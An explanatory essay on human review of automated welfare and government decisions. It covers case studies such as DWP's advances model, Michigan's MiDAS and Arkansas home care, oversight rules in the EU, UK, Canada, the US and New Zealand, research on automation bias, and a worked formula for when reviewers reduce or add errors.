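# Human review of automated government decisions, and why large automated systems are hard to undo

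## How welfare agencies automate decisions and where people remain involved

Agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes and issue licences decide very large numbers of cases, and for several decades they have handed parts of this work to software. In an automated decision, software sets the outcome of a person's case, whether or not someone then approves it. Australian federal agencies have used automated decisions since 2001, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, and in 2023, 275 public bodies in New South Wales reported using them. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), which covered parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits, called official decisions by computer common. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, by researchers working in eight countries, describes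 software in European welfare offices that ranges from fixed decision trees to predictive risk scores and chatbots.

When critics say that an automated system could make mistakes, agencies usually answer that a person reviews the result. "Real people always make the final call", a spokesperson for the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Specialists call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or may change, the system's output before it takes effect. Many laws and policies now require it. How much protection it gives depends on the stage at which that person is involved, because a claim passes through several programs and several people.

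### From caseworker to computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how automation developed in the Dutch student grants department. Officials there once judged each applicant's talent and need. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. In the mid-1960s the department introduced computers, at first only to store records and print decisions. But a computer can take over a step only if the previous step provides information in a standard form, so the department kept replacing judgement with fixed categories. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for every assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

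After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms, and the computer produced and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Electronic forms later made most of the typists unnecessary. Bovens and Zouridis found a similar change in Dutch traffic fines. They limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

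### The path of a claim

Suppose someone who has lost their job applies for an income benefit. The details vary by country, and no single agency is a good example of every step.

A claim starts with a form, which the claimant fills in online or a clerk types in from paper. The agency treats these entries as the facts of the case, so an error carries through to every later step unless somebody notices it.

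Software then compares the form with other bodies' records, which agencies call data matching. The Dutch student grant system could draw income data from the tax authority and personal details from municipalities. DWP runs matching systems that highlight discrepancies between its own data and those of other government agencies, as the legal magazine Counsel explains. The comparison can be indirect. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) mentions a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that checked an address's water use against the number of people who claimed to live there. A discrepancy may point to fraud, but it may equally come from an old record, a typing mistake or two agencies defining income differently. An official can look into the discrepancy at this point, but in some systems nobody does.

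Some systems are rules-based, which means they apply written if-then rules to a person's data. The Dutch speeding fine is a simple example. A camera records the number plate, and if the car was 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, the owner gets a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Anyone with the rule and the facts can check the result by hand.

A risk score is a number, usually from a statistical model, that estimates how likely an event such as fraud is in a given case. Claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model trained on the outcomes of past advances estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes it publicly in *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A score is harder to check than a fine because it describes what tends to be true of similar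 requests, so an honest claimant may get a high score even when the model is working correctly.

Zajko notes that simple rules suit eligibility screening, while machine learning is good at finding patterns such as hidden signs of fraud. Machine learning can be less widely used than the attention it gets suggests. In a 2025 ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the UK government said the Advances model was then the only machine-learning model DWP had deployed at scale in live service.

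In the Dutch grants system, the calculation itself was the decision. For Universal Credit advances, the software refers high-risk requests to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. DWP does not show the employee the risk rating or disclose that the model made the referral, and it mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group. These are sensible precautions against a reviewer simply agreeing with the model. DWP states that humans make all payment decisions, but in the same record it compares the delay to reviewed requests with that of requests "approved automatically". This most likely means that people decide the requests picked out by the model or another fraud control, and software approves the rest.

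The agency then sends a notice and either pays or refuses. It may later try to recover money it has already paid, which is the step that made Australia's Robodebt scheme notorious. Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with MiDAS, a fraud-detection system it introduced in 2013. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 people were accused of fraud over two years with no human involvement. The state demanded repayment plus penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. The design of the notices also led people to admit to fraud by accident.

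The last form of review is the appeal, which the affected person starts after the decision has taken effect. When Dutch motorists were fined, a person first looked at the case only if the motorist appealed, and few did. UK claimants can appeal a refused advance through the ordinary route; DWP has no separate process for decisions that involved the model.

### Four human roles

People therefore have four roles in this process. One employee may fill two of them, but each role involves different work.

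| Role | When the person acts | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the data | Before the calculation | The facts on file in one case |
| Approving the output | After the calculation, before it takes effect | The outcome of one case |
| Monitoring the system | At intervals, across many cases | The rules, the model, or whether the system runs at all |
| Hearing appeals | After the decision takes effect, if the claimant objects | The outcome of one case and, in some courts, the agency's reading of the law |

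Public promises of human review nearly always refer to the person who approves the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm delivers a particular prediction or decision. He calls governance of the system as a whole "institutional oversight" and treats it separately.

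An override occurs when an approver replaces the system's output with a different decision. An override and a successful appeal can leave the claimant with the same money, but they are legally separate and can interfere with each other. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, asks officials who commission a new law to consider whether a substituted decision is itself open to merits review, a fresh decision on the facts and the law. If the statute doesn't specify this, a claimant may be unsure how to challenge the decision.

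Monitoring gets less publicity than approval, although a fault that affects every case in the same way is much easier to see across thousands of files than in one. DWP regularly assesses the Advances model for fairness, and retrains it if performance drops significantly or an assessment finds statistical disparities between groups. Outsiders can do some of this monitoring too. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), a public body concerned with citizens' rights, examined whether the model uses nationality as a risk factor. DWP showed the Authority's staff enough to assure them that it does not, but the information was classified, so the public cannot check it. The Swedish National Audit Office found that agencies in Sweden had automated effectively, but judged their control and follow-up inadequate.

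### Why agencies automate, and what worries their critics

The fair comparison for any automated system is with the officials it replaces, and the classic account of those officials is unflattering. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what they receive. The public wants these employees to apply fixed rules impartially, but also to be compassionate and flexible when someone's circumstances are unusual. More of one tends to mean less of the other, so reformers reduce officials' discretion in one period and expand it in the next.

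When caseloads are heavy, officials who trained to respond to individuals end up processing them in bulk. Lipsky found that at best they do this fairly, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. More rules do not necessarily help. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could consistently apply only the most basic ones. Even so, Lipsky thought society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", because some tasks need a person who can observe and respond to the situation.

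Agencies that automate have usually put more weight on impartiality, and past decisions by officials illustrate why. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A girl might receive less than a boy on the ground that she could sew her own clothes. A program that doesn't record whether applicants have cars or can sew cannot repeat those particular injustices. Unequal treatment still occurs. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Neglected preventive work to counteract ethnic discrimination in decision-making* (2026) describes indications of ethnic discrimination in agencies' decisions about individuals. There is also some evidence that automation can improve accuracy. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert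 systems fully supported them. Green, a critic of how governments use algorithms, accepts evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants.

The volume of claims is the other main reason agencies automate. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new Universal Credit claimants in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It previously required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance, which was slow for claimants and expensive for the department. Fraud is also a real problem. Gilman, a critic of these systems, reports an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, and she attributes most of today's benefits fraud to organised criminals.

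The savings from automation are less certain than agencies tend to suggest. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, but that ratio alone doesn't show how many flagged claimants were honest. According to Civil Service World, the returns are at most about £1.6 million a year, and DWP did not say whether they exceed its spending on the model.

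A faulty program can harm many more people than a prejudiced caseworker because it affects everyone whose data it processes. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks, and advises that the risks are greater for decisions that need more human thought.

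In 2016, Arkansas tried to save money on home care by replacing the nurses who assessed disabled residents with an algorithm. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that the system left severely disabled people alone for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet, and that it cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". A nurse assessing him in person would probably not have made that mistake. State officials later admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked.

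Critics also fear bias. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* describes the Advances model, which by its count profiled around a million people in a year, as riddled with bias. DWP sees minimal concerns of discrimination. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the department withholds the model's design and training data.

Discretion remains even when caseworkers lose it, because someone has to turn the statute into code and decide what its vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this makes system designers policy makers, as caseworkers once were. For example, the designers of the Dutch grants software built in one interpretation of the travel expenses rules, and the program applied it to students until an administrative court rejected it.

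### Three things that undoing can mean

When a system turns out to be wrong, people say that the agency should undo it. That can mean three separate jobs.

The first is to stop the system from producing more decisions. A federal court did this in Arkansas when it barred the state from using the home-care algorithm. Such an order affects only future decisions by the agency it names. Calo and Citron noted in 2020, for example, that officials in New York were still using the same algorithm.

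Correcting past decisions is a different task, usually called remediation. The agency has to find the wrong decisions, change them, and repay or compensate the people affected. In Michigan this led to more than a decade of litigation. Payments also can't undo all the harm. More than a thousand of the accused had declared bankruptcy, and others had lost the chance of a home or a job because of damaged credit scores.

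Replacing an automated system means rebuilding its functions in new software or returning them to staff, since claims keep arriving regardless. The Dutch grants agency ran different schemes on different computer systems, with the same students recorded in several of them. In about 1996, it began replacing these with a single system for the whole organisation.

An agency can switch a program off without repaying the money it wrongly collected, repay its victims while the program keeps running, or build new software and load the old false debts into it. Returning decisions to staff is often the hardest change to arrange. AUTO-WELF reports that many caseworkers who work alongside automated systems lose skill in their own subject, and in the fully automated agencies that Bovens and Zouridis describe, the hundreds of case managers have gone. The people who remain design systems, manage production,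 answer questions from the public or handle objections. None of them decides ordinary claims, so an agency that wanted to go back to human decisions would first have to recruit and train people to make them.

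## What laws and policies ask of the human reviewer

Promises of human review appear in data protection statutes, government directives, software manuals and court judgments. Green collected 41 such documents to find out what reviewers are supposed to do. He searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic and news articles, and kept the documents on how people should use or oversee an algorithm. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed kinds of American risk score. Criminal courts use one kind in bail and sentencing decisions. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania choose which reports to investigate by predicting whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years.

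Green then read each document for its main idea about the human role, and sorted the 41 into three groups.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A human part in the decision, or safeguards such as a right to human review afterwards | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
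| Human discretion | 14 | Freedom for staff to depart from the output | Allegheny County's rules for its screening tool |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | More than a token check | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts cover only the documents Green found, so they don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Nine of the twenty limits on solely automated decisions are national versions of the GDPR rule, and ten of the fourteen documents on discretion come from the two American tools, which he chose because they were controversial. The survey is better evidence of how governments justify these systems. Allegheny County, for example, predicted "few, if any, unintended adverse effects given workers' willingness to use their own discretion".

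None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines it precisely, but Green found three recurring requirements in them: reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, understand how it reaches its results, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output.

### Green's argument

Green begins with what reviewers can do. Some accept wrong outputs. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Others override the software, often making the decision worse. American judges frequently rejected a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score.

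Green argues that a limit on solely automated decisions lets an agency comply by adding a person who approves everything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar point about the GDPR. Once a person has taken part in a decision, important protections no longer apply, and the claimant may learn little about what that person did. Green also argues that a right to review afterwards helps only claimants who know about it and can wait for the result, and that discretion lets staff override right answers as well as wrong ones. On meaningful review, he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training failed to remove over-reliance.

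Green then argues that the policies permit the systems anyway. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders. The court required a written list of concerns about errors and bias to accompany the score, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If the score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to consult it, and if it does, its quality matters and the judge's discretion doesn't correct its flaws.

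Green concludes from these two steps that human review gives false assurance and shifts blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Green's view, Austria's public employment service made incompatible claims about an algorithm that guides support for job seekers. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, then called it a second opinion when the public objected.

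Researchers can measure whether reviewers catch errors, in experiments and in working agencies. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, so it may not apply to an official who compares a benefit calculation with a payslip. He also cites a study in which staff overrode many of the Allegheny tool's errors, and he accepts that research could improve human review, though nobody yet knows by how much.

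The claim that promises of review lead agencies and courts to allow bad systems is harder to test, because it depends on what they would have done without the promise. In *Loomis*, the court gave judicial discretion as a reason to allow a score, but that doesn't show it would otherwise have banned the score. Detroit is likewise one case in which front-line staff were blamed, and only a wider set of investigations could show how often this happens. Green also holds that some systems, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. That is a value judgement, which studies of reviewers can't settle.

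### Whether a legal duty can make review real

A defender of these laws could answer that Green describes agencies that have carried out their duties badly. If a court can set aside a decision because the review was a formality, the agency has a reason to give its reviewers time, training and authority. European regulators have tried to create this incentive. The data protection authorities' joint advisory body wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it.

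This is a reasonable answer, but it is a factual claim about how agencies respond to legal risk, which Green's survey of texts cannot test. It depends partly on whether anyone can prove that a review was a sham. Both regulators warned that when reviewers agree with the software too often, the decision may count as solely automated. But if the software is right in 98 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would change only two results, and an inspector checking a few dozen files could hardly tell that reviewer from one who agrees with everything. Staff who changed ten of the 100 results to look independent would make the decisions worse.

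Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar problem in court. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the case deserves. To prove that this bias affected a decision, a claimant usually has to know what the right decision would have been, which often nobody can establish. A duty is therefore easier to enforce when it concerns things that leave a record, such as whether the reviewer had authority to change the result or opened the claimant's documents. Current laws differ considerably in how much of this they specify.

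### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by statistical models. The article makes exceptions for consent, for contracts, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The third exception matters most to a benefits agency, since a parliament can pass a statute that allows the agency's software to decide claims.

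The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to meet future payments. It argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice. The court rejected this argument. According to the National Law Review's summary of the ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract.

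The judgment closes part of the gap that Green identified, because a company can no longer rely on merely having a person at the end of the process. It may also apply to government. If fraud investigators almost always follow a risk score, a claimant could argue that the score is the decision. But the court was dealing with a private company and a separate lender, so it is less certain that the judgment covers a single agency that both calculates and uses a score. The claimant would also need evidence of how staff behave, which the agency usually holds.

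In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states then left the change out of their first draft compromise. Governments were still negotiating the wider package in April 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

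The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires a system's provider, the company or body that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

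They doubt that the provider is the right party to bear the duty about awareness of automation bias. Over-reliance happens in the office that uses the system, and research traces it partly to individual motivation and the organisation of work, which the provider doesn't control. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but the duty about awareness rests on the provider. A provider might try to meet that duty with a warning in the manual, which would do little for an official who has three minutes for each file.

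These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed in May to postpone them, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The amending law, which took effect in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit eligibility and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the Act will not cover many of the systems that agencies use. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a faulty benefit formula, however many claimants it affected, would generally fall outside Article 14.

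### The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22. The Act permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

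The Act also makes the regulators' word "meaningful" part of the legal test. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it, and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that settle whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. The Act sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, information or training.

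This leaves room for disagreement about cases such as DWP's fraud model for Universal Credit advances. DWP can fairly say that its employees are meaningfully involved, because they decide on flagged requests without ever seeing the risk rating. A claimant could reply that profiling delayed the money before anyone looked at the file.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in systems with a greater likely impact, which federal agencies rate on a four-level scale. At the two lower levels, agencies may let software make decisions without a human. At the two higher levels, the 2021 version that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a final decision by a human. This requirement is clearer than a general call for meaningful review because an agency can check whether a person made the final decision, though that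 check doesn't show whether the person examined the case.

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the current policy on federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum. Under this policy, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and ways to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. The policy combines human review of individual decisions with the institutional checks that Green prefers.

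The memorandum binds federal agencies only. State agencies ran both Michigan's fraud-detection system and Arkansas's home-care algorithm, and the rules for such programmes come mostly from the states. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states that are introducing inventories, impact assessments and duties of human review. Spatola fears that legislators will check whether a person can formally intervene but neglect whether the workload lets that person do so in practice.

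### New Zealand

New Zealand's new welfare law lets software make benefit decisions without a person's approval and relies on human review when somebody objects. Section 363A of the Social Security Act already let the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) automate decisions in what the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) called "limited situations". The new law removes the list of permitted subjects. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Legislation) now lets MSD approve a system to make any decision or exercise any power under the provisions that the section covers, which include assistance programmes outside legislation.

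Parliament passed the bill under urgency in late May 2026, skipping the select committee stage, when the public can comment. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Scott Simpson, as saying that "human judgement will remain where it is needed". MSD said the changes would not involve generative AI. Opponents compared the plan with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

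MSD must keep a standard for its automated systems, and the amended law lists seven topics it must address, including human oversight. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about the standard, but approves the text itself. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that MSD can rewrite the standard without going back to Parliament. That is true of the details, but the amended law prevents MSD from dropping human oversight as a topic.

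The current version, in the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement", so nobody has to approve the result before it takes effect. The section on human oversight covers only challenges to decisions. MSD must give claimants a clear way to object, and the reviewers must be people with the power to correct the decision and to look beyond its automated part. This describes a reviewer's powers more precisely than most of the documents in Green's survey do. Another section requires regular monitoring.

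One clause on bias comes close to what Green warned about. If the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) cannot remove bias from an automated process or reduce it enough, it must add substantial human involvement. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the standard's requirements for automated decisions stop applying. Other safeguards may still apply, including MSD's separate framework on privacy, human rights and ethics. The clause relies on the person to correct the bias, but the standard doesn't require MSD to test whether they do. MSD cited this clause as a protection for Māori, who are overrepresented among claimants, in its disclosure statement for Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

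*Modernising our processes* (2026), a public statement by Work and Income, the MSD service that deals with claimants, describes the automated decisions as ones that follow set criteria and need no discretion. But the standard also allows MSD to automate discretionary decisions once the official responsible for the process has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risk.

From 1 July 2026, software helps to run the regular reviews of two New Zealand benefits for people who care for orphans or for children whose parents cannot support them, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The software continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer doesn't respond by the deadline. Automatic continuation probably helps nearly everyone it affects, and a clerk reading the same form would add little.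 Suspension is riskier because a carer who doesn't respond may be in hospital or may never have received the letter, and the software cannot distinguish these carers from one who no longer qualifies. A person looks at the case only after the payment has stopped and the carer has got in touch.

The laws and policies in this section contain no data on how long reviewers spend on a file or how often they change the result. New Zealand's reviewers, for instance, have clear authority to restore a wrongly suspended benefit, but only the ministry's case records will show how many of the carers whose benefits are suspended reach a reviewer, and what happens to their payments in the meantime.

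## Theory: what a reviewer can catch, and the arithmetic of reviewing millions of cases

Authority to change a decision does little for a claimant if the reviewer never notices that the decision is wrong. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. New Zealand's standard gives reviewers the power to intervene. Research on whether overseers recognise problems began with psychologists and engineers studying factories and aircraft.

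### Why checking is harder than deciding

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how the work of industrial plant operators changed when computers took over the controls. Designers often considered operators unreliable and tried to remove them, but still left them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These were chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

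People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a reviewer can tick the boxes on a form just as inattentively.

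A benefits reviewer has an easier job in some respects, because the file doesn't change during review and the reviewer doesn't have to react within seconds. But errors are still rare. If the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases and each file takes ten minutes, the reviewer sees one wrong result and 49 correct ones in about eight hours of reading. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the reviewer would see roughly one wrong result a month.

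Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This suggests that complacency depends partly on workload. An official with a queue of phone calls and a screen of results that are nearly always right will probably give the calls more attention. An agency that adds review to an already full job creates this competition for attention.

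Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists a similar task. An AI system had graded student tests, and the participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers where they thought the AI was weak. These were four small workshops about software design, so they are evidence of how the task feels, not of how many errors people catch.

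Reviewers also lose the skills they need. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. She reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual control, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in a benefits office. Someone who has decided claims for ten years may sense that an amount looks odd, while a recruit who has only approved the computer's results has little to compare it with.

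One remedy is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, there is good empirical evidence that handing control back to operators from time to time prevents complacency. An agency could do this by giving reviewers some claims to decide from scratch, but it would lose some of the savings from automation. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, might need the most spending on training.

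Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting them. She called checking them "an impossible task". This problem applies more to a risk score than to a benefit formula, which a trained official can work through by hand, though that means doing the work again. She cited a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An agency therefore has to choose between a thorough review that saves little labour and a quick one that misses more.

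### Why reviewers get the blame

Reviewers can be held responsible for errors they had little chance of catching. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the people behind it.

Her main examples are a nuclear accident and a plane crash. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators relied on misleading readings and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but managers had known for weeks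 about the blockages that started the accident, and engineers had designed a control room that made it hard for operators to see what was happening.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. They failed to carry out a fairly simple recovery, and all 228 people on board died. Elish notes that American news coverage focused on the pilots, although the manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

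These cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but Elish chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often it does. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. Benefit errors tend to emerge slowly, which may protect caseworkers, but they could still be blamed because every file names the person who approved it.

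### The review formula

Reviewers can miss a wrong decision, and they can also spoil a correct one. Suppose that software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong decisions, which is the catch rate. They also wrongly change a share *f* of the correct decisions, the false-override rate. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

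The first term is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the correct decisions they change to wrong ones. Without review, the share of wrong decisions would be *e*, so review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

In an invented example, an agency's software makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 2 percent wrong. Reviewers look at every case, catch 60 percent of the errors and wrongly change 3 percent of the correct decisions.

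- The software makes 20,000 errors. Reviewers correct 12,000 and miss 8,000.
- Of the 980,000 correct decisions, reviewers spoil 29,400.
- The total after review is 37,400 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as before.

These reviewers leave 97 percent of the correct decisions alone, which is not especially careless. But there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so a small rate of false overrides affects a lot of people. Even if the reviewers caught every error, their false overrides would create 29,400 wrong decisions, more than the software made by itself. If they caught 60 percent of the errors, they would have to wrongly override no more than about 1.2 percent of correct decisions to break even. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 167,000 staff hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people.

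The same reviewers would be very useful if the software were worse. With these values of *d* and *f*, review starts to help once the software is wrong in more than about 4.8 percent of cases. If these imaginary reviewers had checked Michigan's fraud accusations, they would have reduced the number of wrong decisions from 930 in every 1,000 to about 374. That would have spared many people, but hundreds of false accusations would have remained, and a system that bad needs to be switched off.

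### Changing the assumptions

Agencies rarely need to review everything. Suppose the software can pick out 50,000 doubtful cases that contain half of its 20,000 errors. Reviewers with the same catch and false-override rates would correct 6,000 errors and wrongly overturn 1,200 correct decisions. The total number of errors would fall to 15,200, and the work would take about 8,300 hours. Because a fifth of these cases are wrong, review would reduce errors unless reviewers overturned more than 15 percent of the correct decisions.

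This is by far the best result in the example, but it depends on selecting the right cases. The other 10,000 errors never reach a person. A faulty benefit formula produces no warning that a result is uncertain, so the agency could easily fail to select the cases it affects. DWP's Advances model selects requests that show signs of fraud, not cases where the software may be wrong. An agency can estimate the errors it is missing by having staff decide a random sample of the unselected cases.

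The formula also counts every error equally, though some are much worse than others. Refusing money to someone who can't buy food is usually worse than paying someone who narrowly fails to qualify. Suppose all the software's errors in the original example are wrong refusals, and all the reviewers' false overrides are undeserved payments. Review then corrects 12,000 wrong refusals but adds 29,400 undeserved payments. Anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is more than about two and a half times as bad as an undeserved payment should prefer review, even though it increases the number of errors. If the reviewers' mistakes were mostly refusals, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants, giving wrong refusals more weight would strengthen the case against review.

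Reviewers also need information that the software didn't have. Suppose an employer reports a worker's annual pay as a monthly figure, and the software refuses the claim. If the reviewer sees only the same figure, the refusal looks correct. Even conscientious reviewers will catch almost no errors of this kind, though a payslip or a phone call to the claimant would reveal the mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, because their instruments gave them no better information.

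If three-quarters of the software's errors come from bad data that reviewers can't check, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the rest, the overall catch rate drops to 15 percent. Review would then reduce the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly changed fewer than about 0.3 percent of the correct decisions.

| Invented case, 1,000,000 decisions | Wrong decisions after review | Staff hours |
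|---|---|---|
| No review | 20,000 | 0 |
| Review of every case | 37,400 | 167,000 |
| Review of every case, with three-quarters of errors in data that reviewers can't check | 46,400 | 167,000 |
| Review of 50,000 doubtful cases containing half the errors | 15,200 | 8,300 |

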